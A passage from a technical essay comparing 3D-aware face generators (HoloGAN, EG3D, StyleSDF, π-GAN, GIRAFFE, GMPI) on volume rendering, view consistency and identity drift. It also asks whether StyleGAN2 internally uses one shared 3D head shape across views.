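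HoloGAN's poor result in the rotation test shows that a 3D grid doesn't guarantee a stable face. It also made much less realistic faces than later generators, with an FID of 90.9 in Or-El and colleagues' tests against 11.5 for their own StyleSDF. Some of its measured identity drift may therefore come from image flaws that distort ArcFace's measurements.

Later designs mostly use volume rendering. The generator assigns a density $\sigma$ and a colour $c$ to every point in space. To find the colour of a pixel, the renderer follows a ray $r$ from the camera through that pixel and adds up the colours along it:

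$$C(r) = \int T(t)\,\sigma(r(t))\,c(r(t))\,dt, \qquad T(t) = \exp\Big(-\int_0^t \sigma(r(s))\,ds\Big)$$

$T(t)$ is the share of light that gets through from distance $t$ to the camera. Empty space has zero density, so it adds nothing to the image. Behind a solid surface $T$ is almost zero, so the skin hides what lies behind it. Moving the camera changes the rays but not the density, so every rendering comes from the same shape by design, as in Marr's 3D model.

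*Efficient Geometry-aware 3D Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) introduced EG3D, one of the best-known generators of this kind. Its convolutional network, much like StyleGAN2's, produces three feature planes at right angles to one another. To describe a point in space, EG3D projects it onto each plane and looks up the features there. *Real-Time Radiance Fields for Single-Image Portrait View Synthesis* (2023) explains that EG3D then averages the three sets of features, and that it is trained on single photographs with estimated camera positions. These positions give EG3D information about pose that an ordinary StyleGAN doesn't receive.

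Volume rendering is slow, so EG3D typically renders features at 128×128 and enlarges them to as much as 512×512 with StyleGAN2-style layers. Those layers work in 2D and could draw details differently from each angle. To discourage this, the discriminator receives the small rendering together with the final picture, which pushes the generator to make them match. The discriminator also receives the camera position.

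EG3D's mapping network also receives the camera viewpoint, along with the latent code, as *NeRF-GAN Distillation for Efficient 3D-Aware Generation with Convolutions* (2023) describes. If a user changes this viewpoint input while moving the rendering camera, the volume itself can change, and the face can become a different person's. Keeping the input fixed while moving the camera avoids this.

StyleSDF represents the surface more sharply. Like GAN2X, it has a network that outputs each point's distance $d$ from the surface (positive outside the head, negative inside), which it then converts into density:

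$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\alpha} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{d/\alpha}}$$

A small $\alpha$ makes the density rise sharply at the surface, and a large $\alpha$ makes the surface fuzzy. StyleSDF renders features at 64×64 and passes them to the remaining layers of a StyleGAN2, which enlarge the picture to 1024×1024.

Or-El and colleagues compared frontal and side depth maps of generated faces. The error was 0.40 for StyleSDF and 11.04 for π-GAN, an earlier volume-rendering generator. π-GAN also has a built-in volume, but that isn't enough to make its depth maps agree, because the volume has no well-defined surface.

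In StyleSDF, teeth can flicker, and a bright highlight can leave a dent in the surface. Expressions also changed as the camera moved, even though the shape stayed the same, because people in FFHQ tend to smile more when they face the camera and StyleSDF lets colour depend on the viewing direction. Training failed when the researchers removed this dependence, so they kept it for training but always supply the frontal direction when generating pictures.

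### No shared shape, or a shape that later layers ignore

Researchers had to build a three-dimensional volume into some GANs, which might suggest that ordinary GANs don't represent one head shape across views and only produce pictures that roughly match. Ordinary GANs may instead represent an approximate shape in their early layers, while their later layers add detail that doesn't follow that shape closely.

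3D-aware generators show that a model can use one 3D shape for every view of a face and still change the person's appearance as the face turns. The generator in *3D-aware Image Synthesis via Learning Structural and Textural Representations* (2021) builds a feature volume, then uses a 2D network to draw the picture. Adding layers to the 2D network improved image quality but made the views less consistent. GIRAFFE, which renders its volume at only 16×16 and leaves the rest to 2D layers, often changes a person's hairstyle or expression with the viewpoint. Identity drift in StyleGAN2 therefore doesn't prove that it lacks a shared 3D shape.

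Badly drawn teeth don't rule out a shared shape either, since StyleSDF's teeth can flicker even though it has an explicit head.

These comparisons show that the second explanation is possible, but not that it is true of StyleGAN, because the designers of the 3D-aware generators built the volume in. A method called GMPI comes closer to showing this, since it adds depth to an existing StyleGAN2. *Efficient Few-shot Identity Preserving Attribute Editing for 3D-aware Deep Generative Models* (Vinod, 2025) explains that GMPI freezes the StyleGAN2's weights and trains an extra network to produce transparency maps. These maps divide the picture among a stack of flat layers at different depths, which a renderer can show from the side.

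GMPI's faces stay consistent as the camera moves because every view uses the same layers, which is much the same reason GAN2Shape's mesh stays consistent. This would be evidence of a shape in StyleGAN2 only if GMPI's extra network finds the depth in StyleGAN2's internal values. The network may instead learn to estimate depth with help from a discriminator that receives the camera position.

A more direct test would be to measure StyleGAN2's reprojection error at several resolutions. If the early layers place the eyes, nose and jaw according to a single 3D head shape, and the later layers only add detail that shifts between views, the error should almost disappear when the images are reduced to 64×64. The nose should still be in the wrong place at that size if the generator doesn't use one shape across views. GAN2X's surfaces fit StyleGAN2's views closely but not exactly, which makes it more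 likely that the error would almost disappear at moderate angles. But the same thing would happen if the early layers blended flat views with the right weights.
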